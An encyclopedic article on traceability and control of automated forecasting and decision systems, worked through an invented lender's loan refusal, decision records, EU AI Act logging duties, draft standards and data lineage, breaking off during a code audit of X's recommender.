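# Control and traceability of algorithmic forecasting and decision-making systems

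## What traceability and control mean for automated forecasts and decisions

Algorithmic forecasting and decision-making systems are software that estimates something unknown about a case and uses the estimate either to advise a person on what to do or to act on its own. Banks use them to assess loan applications, hospitals to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, courts to inform decisions about pretrial release, and schools to find students at risk of dropping out. The software may be a short equation or a large machine-learning model, which derives its settings from past data.

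People who run or supervise an automated forecasting or decision-making system, and people whose cases go through it, may need to find out how it reached a result or to change what it does. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system produced a given result and whether it ran as intended. Controllability is the degree to which an authorised person or outside system can observe a system's state and change it in time.

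### From data to outcome and back

Consider a lender that decides on small personal loans without human involvement. The lender, its equation and its applicant are invented, but the arrangement is realistic: *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines a real online platform that automates both the approval and the pricing of unsecured personal loans. The invented lender computes

z = −2.4 + 1.5 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.35 × (missed payments)

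probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The debt-to-income ratio is the applicant's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. The second line converts z, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. The lender refuses every applicant whose probability of default is above 0.18. One applicant has a ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment, so z = −2.4 + 0.60 + 0.35 = −1.45. The probability is 0.190, so the lender refuses the loan.

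Several steps lead to that refusal. The data come from the application form, a credit agency's file and perhaps the lender's own accounts. The software uses the data to compute features, the numbers that enter the equation, and someone has to define them (for example, by deciding whether a payment four days late counts as missed). The model is the equation with its three fixed numbers, which the lender estimated from earlier loans. It produces a forecast, an estimate of an unknown outcome, which for this applicant is 0.190. A decision rule turns the forecast into an action. Here the rule is the cutoff of 0.18 and the action is the refusal. If the lender makes a loan, the outcome is whether the borrower defaults within some period, such as two years.

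*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain with one more step, called assessment, which sorts people into categories such as "high risk" before anyone acts. In a hospital, the category may determine whether a nurse receives a page, and the nurse then decides what to do. The invented lender has merged assessment and decision, because nobody looks at the application between the score and the refusal.

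Lenders then retrain their models on the outcomes of earlier loans. But a refused applicant never gets to repay or default, so the lender learns only about the people it accepted. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use a deliberately extreme case to prove how far it can mislead. In their imaginary population, everyone would repay a loan. The model has one adjustable number, and at any value above zero the lender accepts only one applicant in ten. The lender sees that everyone it accepted has repaid, retrains on those people alone, and moves the number to the highest value allowed, which lowers the rejected group's scores further. If the lender had outcomes for the whole population, retraining would have set the number to zero, and the lender would have accepted everyone.

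A forecast can also change the outcome it concerns. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank whose estimate of a client's creditworthiness sets the interest rate, which then changes the client's finances. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), such effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Pagan (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, found that such feedback loops can reinforce or reduce existing biases, depending on their type. Anyone tracing a lending decision may therefore need to look beyond the current model, because its coefficients depend partly on whom the lender refused in earlier years.

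### Separating the forecast from the decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) compares a lender's actual decision with two alternatives for the same person. A *normatively correct* decision matches the fact the lender cares about, so a person who will repay gets the loan. An *epistemically correct* decision applies the lender's cutoff to the true probability of repayment for people with the same features. The *actual* decision applies the cutoff to the model's estimate of that probability, using whatever feature values are on file.

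These can differ in several ways in the loan example. Suppose the forecast is exactly right. Of 100 applicants with a true default probability of 0.19, about 81 would repay, but the lender refuses all 100. Each of those 81 refusals is normatively incorrect, although nothing went wrong in the software. Now suppose the missed payment was somebody else's and was added to the applicant's file by mistake. With no missed payments, z is −1.8, the forecast falls to 0.142, and the same rule approves the loan, so the error was in the forecast rather than the rule.

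The rule can also be wrong when the forecast is accurate. If a lender earns G on a loan that is repaid and loses L on one that defaults, it breaks even at a default probability of G / (G + L). A cutoff of 0.18 suits a lender whose loss on a default is about 4.6 times its gain on a good loan. If the loss is actually 4 times the gain, the break-even point is 0.20, and refusing an applicant at 0.190 costs the lender money on average. Improving the model would not fix this. Freiesleben and his co-authors describe the choice of cutoff as ethical because it determines how many mistaken refusals the decision-maker will accept to avoid bad loans.

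A further reason for keeping forecasts and decisions apart is that a forecast is enough to act on only when the effect of the action is already known. Raji and colleagues give the example of an umbrella, which certainly keeps its owner dry, so a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry one. Few decisions about people have effects that are known in advance. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none. They attribute such mixed results to how organisations build, evaluate and implement these tools, as well as to the accuracy of the predictions.

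A forecast may legally count as a decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued, in effect, that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that computing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. When the agency and the lender are separate companies, a trace of a loan refusal has to cover both.

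### Definitions of traceability

The most specific definition now available is in prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent to its members for comment in May 2026. The draft first defines traceability broadly, as the ability to trace an AI system and its history, including how people specified, developed, tested, operated and retired it. For the logging article in the EU's AI Act, a note narrows the term to the ability to reconstruct, from logs that the system generates automatically, "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if a public authority or the system's provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

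The narrow version relies on automatic logs alone, so it excludes a memo explaining the choice of cutoff. It is intended for authorities and providers, not the refused applicant. Because it tests for conformity, the logs could still supply a sufficient account in this sense if the lender's software used another person's missed payment, provided the software ran in its approved version and on loan applications.

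Such logs record events. CEN defines an event more broadly than everyday usage does, as a change of state or circumstances or an expected change that does not occur. If the lender's procedures call for a weekly check of refusals and nobody carries it out, the omission is also an event.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll gives purpose a larger role in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). He argues that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and what they created it for, in enough detail to explain why it behaves as it does. The draft standard's broad definition already covers specification and development, but Kroll also connects those records to the aims of governance and to human understanding of the system. A run-time log can show that the lender's software added 0.35 for a missed payment, but not why the lender chose to score missed payments or whether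 anyone considered leaving them out.

Azarang (2026) points out in *From Traceability to Justifiability* that other fields define traceability differently. In a software engineering standard, it is the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and a verification. In a US government catalogue of security controls, it includes tracing an action to the person or body on whose behalf it was taken. Azarang, who studies software releases, adds a separate term, justifiability, for whether the evidence available at the time permitted a step to go ahead. The distinction also applies to lending, where a complete chain of records can connect the applicant's file to the refusal without establishing that the file was good enough to act on.

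### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, under which courts examine decisions by public bodies. Judges in these cases usually assess how the decision was made rather than whether the outcome was right. They check whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information, ignored what was irrelevant, and avoided even the appearance of bias. The paper proposes that automated decisions, public or private, should be open to the same kind of examination, a property it calls reviewability. It explicitly borrows the law's approach but not its standards.

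Their framework divides the process into four stages, each with its own records:

- commissioning, which covers defining the problem, assessing likely impacts and buying in products or services
- model building, which covers collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model
- decision-making, which covers deployment, use and consequences
- investigation, which covers audit and disclosure.

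The main argument for this approach is that much of what it covers lies outside the model. Problems often begin in a system's purpose or its designers' assumptions, which an explanation of the model's arithmetic will not reveal. A reviewer can also do useful work without understanding the model. They can check whether the lender used irrelevant information by examining the choice of features, the training data and the inputs for the case.

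Commissioning records can matter as much as technical ones. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not get information on how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and its intellectual property was protected. They recommend that buyers secure a way to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information.

Reviewability requires selective record-keeping, because indiscriminate recording creates privacy risks and may leave a reviewer unable to find the important entry among thousands of others. Under the framework, records should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the person who will receive the account. *Accountability Capture*, a later paper by an overlapping group (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues), divides records into two kinds. Records *from* a system, such as the logged score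 of 0.190, describe what it did, while records *about* a system describe how people commissioned, built and monitored it. The narrow European definition relies on records from the system, whereas Kroll's definition and the reviewability framework need both kinds.

### Control

The vocabulary of control comes from engineering. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets it out for AI. It adopts an existing definition of control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and taking corrective action when the two differ. A controller is an authorised human or other external agent that does this. Software can be a controller if it is external to the system under control, for example a program that suspends lending when refusals rise sharply.

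A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can intervene. The lender's system might have one control point for changing the cutoff, another for sending an application to a loan officer, and a third for stopping all automatic decisions. Not every controller can use all of them. A loan officer might be able to replace a single refusal with an approval, which is an override, but not change the cutoff.

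In a transfer of control, one party releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The handover does not in itself change what the system is doing. Both steps are necessary, because if the loan officer logs off and no colleague takes over the queue, nobody can intervene.

A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state. The worst is an out-of-control state, in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions.

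ISO/IEC distinguishes between a system that fails to operate as specified and one that is unsafe, using a loan system as an example. If the system wrongly predicts that an applicant is a poor risk and blocks the approval, it has failed to operate as specified but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. This makes sense from the lender's side, since refusing is often the cautious choice when something may be broken. It is less convincing from the applicant's side. The definition depends on "unwanted consequences" without settling who must not want them, and a person who loses a home for lack of a loan has suffered one. An organisation that applies the specification will need to decide whose consequences count.

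### Why records and control need each other

TS 8200 requires a controllable system to be able to represent its state to a controller, and to accept and execute instructions that change that state. ISO/IEC lists logging as one of the technical means of observing a state, so records help make control possible.

#### Example – a faulty update

The hypothetical lender installs a software update that counts every missed payment twice. An applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.20 and one missed payment should have a forecast of 0.148 and receive a loan, but the updated software calculates 0.198 and rejects the application.

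If the lender keeps perfect logs but cannot stop the system or restore the previous version, the mistaken refusals will continue over the weekend. The logs will record each one in full detail, which may help the applicants later.

Now suppose the lender has a stop switch but keeps no records. A manager notices that refusals have gone up. The cause could be a fault or weaker applicants, and the manager cannot tell which. If the system is working properly, stopping it would turn away good borrowers. If it is faulty and the manager stops it, the lender still cannot identify which refused applicants it should now approve.

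### Questions a trace should answer

Under the definitions above, someone examining a decision should be able to answer the questions below from its decision record (the stored data about that one decision) and the documents the record refers to. The answers shown are for the invented refusal.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The lender refused a loan application, on a stated date and at a stated time. |
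| From what inputs? | A debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment, with the source of each. |
| By which version and rule? | The equation with −2.4, 1.5 and 0.35, and refusal above 0.18. |
| Why? | The forecast of 0.190 was above the cutoff. |
| On whose authority? | That of the manager who approved the cutoff and allowed the software to refuse without review. |
| With what result? | The applicant received no loan. Whether they would have repaid is unknown. |

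The answer to "why" gives only the arithmetic. A fuller answer would include the lender's reasons for treating a missed payment as grounds for refusal, which are in documents written before the application.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a longer list, which includes how confident the system was and which other systems took part. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions, including where a person can challenge the decision and what the decision does *not* establish. Recording what a decision does not establish is useful in lending, where another company might read a refusal as proof that the applicant is unreliable, when it shows only that one forecast exceeded one lender's cutoff.

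Brandes also separates the quality of a record from the merits of the decision. An accurate and complete record can describe a mistaken decision. If the missed payment belonged to another person, the record would show that the lender relied on it and where it came from, and a reviewer would need that entry to find the error.

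## What a decision record has to contain

Someone reviewing the loan refusal needs to know what happened, which inputs, version and rule were used, why the loan was refused, on whose authority, and what resulted. The table shows a record that contains this information. The loan and the record's identifiers and dates are invented.

| Field | Value for the refusal | What a reviewer cannot answer without it |
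|---|---|---|
| Decision number and type | 48213, personal loan | What happened? A later complaint or correction also has nothing to attach to. |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:06:21 UTC | What happened, and when? |
| Inputs and their sources | Debt-to-income ratio 0.40, from the application form; one missed payment, from the credit agency's file | From what inputs? |
| Model version | 3.1, with −2.4, 1.5 and 0.35 | By which version? |
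| Rule version and cutoff | Rule 7, refuse above 0.18 | By which rule, and why? |
| Score | 0.190 | Why? |
| Confidence and data quality | Last checked against outcomes in January 2026; no inputs missing | Did the lender have reason to doubt the score? |
| Authority | Approval 112, head of credit risk, valid to 31 December 2026 | On whose authority? |
| Human action | None | Did a person agree to the refusal? |
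| Action and outcome | Refusal sent at 14:06:22; repayment unknown | With what result? |

The record should contain the input values used in the equation, copied when the score was calculated. Suppose the lender stores only a link to the credit agency's file, and the agency later removes the missed payment because it belonged to someone else. A reviewer who follows the link will find no missed payments, calculate 0.142 and be unable to explain the refusal. Rounding can also make a correct refusal look like an error, for example if the lender refuses applications that score above 0.18 and a score of 0.1803 is recorded as 0.18.

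The cutoff needs its own entry because lenders change it more readily than they change a model. If this lender changes the cutoff to 0.20 in April, a reviewer who applies the new cutoff to the March score will wrongly conclude that the software should have approved the loan.

Confidence is harder to define, because the forecast is itself a probability. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.190 how far off the model might be, so a "confidence" field that repeats the score or gives its complement, 0.810, adds nothing. More useful entries are the date of the last check against outcomes, the share of expected inputs that were present, and the age of the oldest input.

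The entry for human action should be filled in even when nobody acted. An empty field could mean that no one intervened, or that a loan officer did and the software failed to log it.

### Why existing logs each cover a part

Most organisations already hold much of this information, but in different places. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered a decision from end to end. The survey included only formats with a published, machine-readable list of fields.

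In the lender's case, the model management tool would hold version 3.1 and its three numbers, and the rule engine, the software that applies the cutoff, would hold rule 7. An infrastructure monitor would record how many milliseconds the scoring service took to answer a request, and a policy document would contain the approval by the head of credit risk. Unless all four records carry the decision number, someone has to match them by time, which is slow and sometimes ambiguous when the system handles many applications a second.

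Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings it was using, who approved the release and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, software release logs, configuration files and email threads. They propose recording approvals and waivers, and the reasons for them, in the same log as the technical events.

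Three widely known formats illustrate how the coverage divides. The descriptions follow Solozobov's survey, applied here to the loan.

| Format | What it would record about the refusal | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's model for data provenance | That the score came from a particular file and model, through a particular activity, under a named person or organisation | The reason for the action, the quality of the decision and any override |
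| OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring distributed software | Which services handled the application, in what order and for how long | The rationale, the alternatives and whether the decision was adequate |
| Decision logs from Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rule engine | The decision number, time, rule version, input to the rule and result | The model that produced the score, where its inputs came from and any override |

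OPA's logs come closest, since each entry records a decision. But the rule takes the model's score of 0.190 as its input, so the log doesn't show how the model produced that score. A reviewer could confirm that 0.190 is above the 0.18 threshold but would learn nothing about the missed payment.

The gaps exist mostly because there is no agreed list of fields that an outside reviewer could expect to find. A lender could add its own fields to many of these formats, and some, such as the CloudEvents standard for passing messages between systems, can carry any content.

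### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov's answer is the Decision Event Schema, a template for one record per decision. It has six groups of fields:

- context, which covers the inputs, their sources and their versions
- logic, which covers the model, the rules and how the system combined them
- boundaries, which covers other systems that supplied or will use the result
- quality, which covers confidence, missing data and risk level
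- human override
- time, which also covers sequence, retention period and protection against tampering.

The paper pairs each group with a way that records decay. For example, logged inputs can stop matching the real ones. If the lender changes its definition of a missed payment and nobody updates the logging code, the log will keep storing a number the model no longer uses.

Some requirements depend on the kind of decision. The loan refusal is a "hybrid" because a model produced the score and a rule turned it into an action. A detailed record has to describe both and state how they were combined. If a loan officer overrides the software, the record must include the original result, the new result, the time, the officer and the reason. If nobody overrides it, the record must omit the fields for the original and new results, so that a half-completed override can't pass as valid.

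Only ten fields are compulsory in every record: the schema version, decision number, decision type, type of logic, output, whether an override occurred, time, sequence number, a link to the previous record that helps reveal tampering, and the level of detail. Inputs, model version, score and cutoff are not among them, so a record of the refusal could pass validation without showing why the lender refused the loan. The published field list also has no field for the person who approved the cutoff, so the lender would have to add one or link the rule to a separate approval record, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend.

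Solozobov compared the schema with other formats on paper and estimated its running costs from published benchmarks of other systems, but did not measure a working implementation. The choice of features also favours the new schema somewhat. One of the eleven features used to compare it with OPA is whether a format maps its fields to the paper's own list of ways in which records decay, which no earlier format could have done.

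### Storage and sampling

The schema has three levels of detail, which Solozobov calls evidence tiers. Lightweight records hold little more than the ten compulsory fields. Sampled records add the inputs and an abbreviated account of the logic, and full records contain everything. Their sizes matter most for large systems. A company that makes 10 million decisions a day and stores 2 kilobytes (KB) for each needs

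10,000,000 × 2 KB = 20 GB a day

20 GB × 183 days ≈ 3.7 TB over six months.

The same sum for each tier, using Solozobov's estimated sizes, gives the following totals.

| Tier | Size of one record | Six months at 10 million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 0.2–0.5 KB | 0.4–0.9 TB |
| Sampled | 2–5 KB | 3.7–9.2 TB |
| Full | 5–20 KB | 9.2–37 TB |

A single large hard drive can hold 3.7 TB. Backups, search indexes and access controls multiply the cost, but for most lenders disk space is a weak reason to discard inputs. Speed can be a stronger reason. Solozobov estimates that full records become infeasible above about 100,000 decisions a second, even with the fastest methods of protecting a log from tampering, and that the slowest method handles only 3 to 13 a second on one worker. Ten million decisions a day averages 116 a second, so a company making that many would need to choose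 its method carefully.

When full records are too expensive, Solozobov suggests keeping detailed records only for decisions that meet a threshold, such as high risk or low confidence. The threshold then determines which details the company loses.

#### Example – keeping detail only near the cutoff

The lender keeps inputs only for scores within 0.02 of its cutoff because it expects disputes to be about close calls. The refusal at 0.190 falls within that range, so the lender can later trace the missed payment that was recorded by mistake.

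A second applicant also has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40, but the credit agency has added two missed payments that belong to someone else. These errors raise the score from 0.142, at which the lender would have approved the loan, to 0.250. The new score is well clear of the cutoff, so the lender keeps only a lightweight record, which contains less evidence of the mistake than the first applicant's record does of a smaller one.

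Random sampling avoids that bias but misses rare faults. If the lender keeps full records for 1% of applications and a fault affects 50 applications, there is about a 61% chance (0.99^50) that none of those 50 has a full record. A random sample is good enough for estimating an average refusal rate, but any particular applicant has a 99% chance of not being in it.

The schema requires every record to state its tier, so a reviewer can at least tell a deliberately short record from a damaged one. For systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, Solozobov recommends the middle tier for every decision and full records whenever an alert or override occurs.

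### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the lender's equation counts as an AI system, three articles on logging apply to it.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also support monitoring after the system goes on the market and monitoring by the organisation that uses it. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, which uses the system. A lender that builds its own software would normally be both provider and deployer.

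Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

None of the three articles lists the fields to record for a credit decision. Solozobov reads Article 12 as requiring tamper-resistant logs, though the words the paper quotes from the article do not mention tampering. According to the paper, a lightweight record meets the requirements for tamper resistance and automatic recording, but identifying risk situations takes at least the middle tier. A lightweight record also does not identify the model, so it could not by itself show that the version in use was the version placed on the market, which is the test of traceability in the draft European standard on logging. The lender would need a separate log of which version was running when.

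Six months is also short for lending. If the lender counts defaults over two years and deletes its records after six months, it will no longer have the inputs when it learns which accepted loans defaulted. A period "appropriate to the intended purpose" may well be longer than the minimum here, although data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need.

### Two draft standards on logging

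The European standards body CEN is trying to make the duty more specific in its draft standard, prEN 18229-1. Under the draft, the provider first identifies hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to a potential source of harm. It then decides how much traceability the system needs, using a table that links each situation's characteristics to extra requirements. For example, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed.

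The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury to health. The interference can be economic, and it counts even if the person affected is unaware of it. A discriminatory refusal of credit could therefore qualify, and could stay hidden for years if the applicant never learns how the lender treated others. A provider that treats refusals as reversible, on the ground that people can apply again, would keep its logs for a shorter time and should explain that judgement in writing.

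The draft has separate rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. They cover the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review a match.

The other standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is international. The version circulated for comment, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log entry as typically combining a timestamp, a source and the data the log exists to capture. Risk determines which events to detect and which to log. The draft also requires organisations to explain and justify those choices, and to specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory. A lender, for example, has to decide in advance whether its software should keep refusing loans when it can no longer record the refusals.

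ISO/IEC acknowledges in the introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that relevance changes over time. The European draft accordingly requires ongoing reassessment of which events to log. Reassessment cannot recover a field that was not logged for a past decision, even if that field turns out to matter.

The two drafts are meant to work together. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical foundation and the European one as its link to the AI Act. In June 2026 the international text was in final draft, the last stage before publication, while the European text was still out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" and to a European version in final draft. The year in that reference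 does not establish that ISO has published the standard, so organisations should check its status before relying on it.

### Whether a complete log can support a legal finding

A lender might fill in every field and protect the log from alteration, yet still be unable to prove what a court or regulator wants to know. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that this follows from what ordinary logs contain. It considers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment or whether a human could have intervened. To support such a finding, a record must connect the logged event to the relevant legal category and include the relation on which the answer depends, such as who held authority at that moment or which data came from where.

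The entry "Human action: none" shows that nobody stopped the loan refusal, but not whether a loan officer with the power to intervene was on duty, or whether there was time to do so. The table at the start of this section happens to show that the refusal went out one second after the decision. Without that entry, a reviewer could suspect that human oversight was nominal but could not establish it.

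A log that cites approval 112 shows that the software relied on it, but the approval's validity depends on its expiry date, whether it covered this type of loan and whether anyone had revoked it before 3 March.

Janssen's core claim is nearly true by definition, since nobody can recover a fact from a record that neither contains nor implies it. How often real logs lack the necessary facts is an empirical question. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a plain log, one using a log with provenance, and one using a log with provenance and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 paper reports no results. Actual investigators can also consult contracts, staff rotas and witnesses, so they may find facts that are missing from the log.

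Janssen acknowledges that the criterion excludes fairness and non-discrimination, which concern patterns across many decisions, and that a record can meet it and still be false. The practical response for the lender is to list the findings it may have to prove, then work out which fields each one requires. To prove that oversight was possible, for example, it would need to record who was on duty, what they were authorised to change and how long they had.

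### Effects on the people recorded

Decision records describe staff as well as applicants, and staff may change their behaviour in response. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful and thorough.

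Twenty-two respondents said employees had changed their behaviour, sometimes for the better, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the recording. One respondent described people changing data en masse to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. Another mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Forty-seven per cent said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, while 31% cited legal and regulatory compliance.

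These figures come from paid participants on an online research platform, who reported on their own workplaces and often on their colleagues' behaviour. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot establish how much of the behaviour the records caused or how common it is elsewhere. The figures still give reason to doubt that logging leaves the work unaffected.

The risk for the lender is greatest in the fields that people fill in by hand. A loan officer who overrides a refusal has to give a reason. If managers rank officers by their number of overrides, some may stop correcting the software, and others may paste in the same acceptable sentence each time. Either way, the log would look orderly but contain less information. Solozobov similarly concedes that the Decision Event Schema's mandatory fields could become a compliance ritual.

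Recording less would protect staff from some of this but leave applicants worse off. It would be better to limit what the records can be used for. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of records to surveil workers, and regular checks that the categories in a log still describe what people do. The lender can also have software record the inputs, versions and times, so that the officer only has to enter the reason for an override. If the lender also keeps the earlier values when someone edits an entry, the temporary changes that the respondent described would remain visible after the audit.

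## Tracing the data, code and model versions behind a decision

The decision record for the loan refusal lists the inputs, the model version and the rule, but it doesn't explain where each of them came from. Lineage does. It is the recorded chain of data, code and model versions that led to a result, and engineers usually represent it as a graph, as the PROV format does. The graph contains:

- entities, such as a credit file, a feature value, a model version or a score
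- activities, such as a scoring run, which use some entities and generate others
- the people or organisations responsible for each activity.

The links point backwards, from each result to whatever produced it.

### Tracing the refusal backwards

Suppose the applicant disputes the refusal and says they have never missed a payment. A reviewer starts from the refusal and follows the links.

| Item | What produced it | Who is responsible |
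|---|---|---|
| Refusal 48213 | Rule 7, applied to a score of 0.190 | Lender's head of credit risk |
| Score of 0.190 | Model version 3.1, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment | Lender's modelling team |
| "Missed payments: 1" | The lender's counting code, applied to the credit file it received on 3 March 2026 | Lender's data team |
| Credit-file entry for a missed payment | A matching job that attaches creditors' reports to people's files | Credit agency |
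| Creditor's report | A phone company's monthly list of overdue accounts | Phone company |

The phone company's list gives an address in a town where the applicant has never lived. The agency's matching job had compared only names and dates of birth, so it added a missed payment to the applicant's record that belonged to someone with the same name and date of birth. Without that entry, the lender would have approved the loan.

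The lender's own systems all worked correctly. A reviewer who stopped at the third row would have found a genuine credit file and an accurate count, and would probably have rejected the complaint.

### Tracing forwards to other decisions

If the job mismatched one person, it may have mismatched others. To find them, the lender has to trace forwards from the faulty data to every decision that used it.

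Tracing data forward to their later uses is harder than tracing a decision back to its data, because a record normally lists what went into it but not what later used it. A lender must either search all its records or maintain an index that links each input to its uses. The list of uses also keeps growing while the data remain in circulation, and other lenders may have bought the same data.

#### Example – one faulty matching job

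The agency tells the lender that the job ran without an address check from 9 February to 6 March. The lender made 5,200 decisions in that period, and 310 of them used a missed payment that the job had attached. The lender can identify those 310 only if each credit-file entry records which job created it. Otherwise it has to recheck all 5,200 decisions.

For an applicant with no other missed payments, one falsely recorded missed payment turns an approval into a refusal only if the debt-to-income ratio is between about 0.36 and 0.59. Below that range the lender approves the loan despite the false entry, and above it the lender would refuse even without the entry.

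The search also misses decisions made without an entry that should have been in the file. The namesake who missed the payment may have applied too and, because the missed payment was absent from their file, received a loan that the lender should have refused under its rule. That decision never used the misplaced entry, so no link leads to it. To find it, the lender would have to ask the agency which people's files should have contained the entries.

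If the lender has since retrained its model on data from that period, lineage also links every decision by the new version to the faulty job. Lineage doesn't show how strong that link is, and a few wrong rows may barely change the model's three numbers.

### Storing features as they stood at the time

Credit data arrive late, and agencies correct them. Suppose the applicant misses a payment on 20 February and the agency reports it on 15 March. In April, a reviewer who searches the database for "missed payments before 3 March" will find one that the lender could not have known about when it refused the loan.

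The lender therefore needs to record both when each event happened and when it received the information. The reviewer can then use a point-in-time query to retrieve everything the lender had received by the time of the decision. When the agency withdraws the namesake's payment, the lender should add the correction as a new entry with its own date. If the lender overwrites the old entry, it may no longer be able to find the other decisions that relied on that entry.

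Training data need the same care. If the lender trains a model on loans from 2024 but takes the features from today's credit files, borrowers who defaulted will have missed payments on file *because* they defaulted. Missed payments will then look more predictive than they are at the time of application, and the weight of 0.35 will be too high. The record of a live decision would not reveal this error, since the lender would have applied the weight exactly as the model specified.

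### Chains that cross organisations

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed extending lineage beyond data to whole chains of decisions. It defines decision provenance as information about a decision's inputs, its nature and its effects further along the chain, covering both the design and operation of systems. In one example, a faulty sensor reading disrupts other systems, but the connection is hidden because the disruption happens later and elsewhere.

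They point out that organisations usually lose track of data once it moves to another system or organisation. In the loan example, the phone company, the agency and the lender each hold part of the record. The data could be traced only because each company kept an identifier that the next could use and was willing to answer questions.

Organisations can capture the links in two ways. Developers can build recording into each application, which captures what they consider important but misses what they didn't anticipate. Alternatively, the operating system or platform can record every flow of data it observes. This misses less, but it produces very large records and still can't capture why an employee did something. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need both, with common standards so that the records can be combined.

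Incentives are a further difficulty, because the records may incriminate the organisation that keeps them. Records can also clear it of blame, so it has some reason to keep them. The paper sets out a concept and a research agenda but doesn't test a working system.

Tracing data can take a lot of work even within one company. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) cites an estimate from a leaked Facebook memo that comprehensively tracking the internal use of personal data would take five years and hundreds of person-years of work. The paper proposes a protocol called OTRACE that would let consumers see who holds their data, for what purpose and with whom the holder shares it. A dishonest company could still misuse data but would risk detection and legal penalties, so the protocol depends on a regulator or court that will act.

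### A code-level audit of X's recommender

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the code that X, formerly Twitter, has released for its "For You" timeline to test how far publishing source code makes decisions traceable. The system forecasts how likely a viewer is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each post, then uses the forecasts to decide what to show. Such audits are rare. They cite a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, which found that only one had inspected source code directly.

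They examined the version that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines of code. Starting from the finished timeline, they worked backwards through each component to whatever supplied it, until the trail either ended inside the release or left it. They also checked that the pipeline serving the timeline could reach each component, and set aside any code that it couldn't. They sorted the rest into four classes:

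- fully inspectable, where the release contains both the logic and its settings
- parameter-dependent, where the logic is visible but X sets the live values elsewhere
- interface only, where the code calls a service or model that X has not released
- opaque, where only a name appears.

To illustrate the method, they followed a reply written by a user with a paid blue check mark and scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that user.

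| Stage | What the code shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts | A service merges about 35 sources | Which sources run and how many posts each supplies |
| First filters | The system drops duplicates, posts already seen and posts over 48 hours old | Nothing |
| Adding data | The system attaches the author's check-mark status, a similarity score and, if switched on, labels from X's language model, Grok | The services that supply them |
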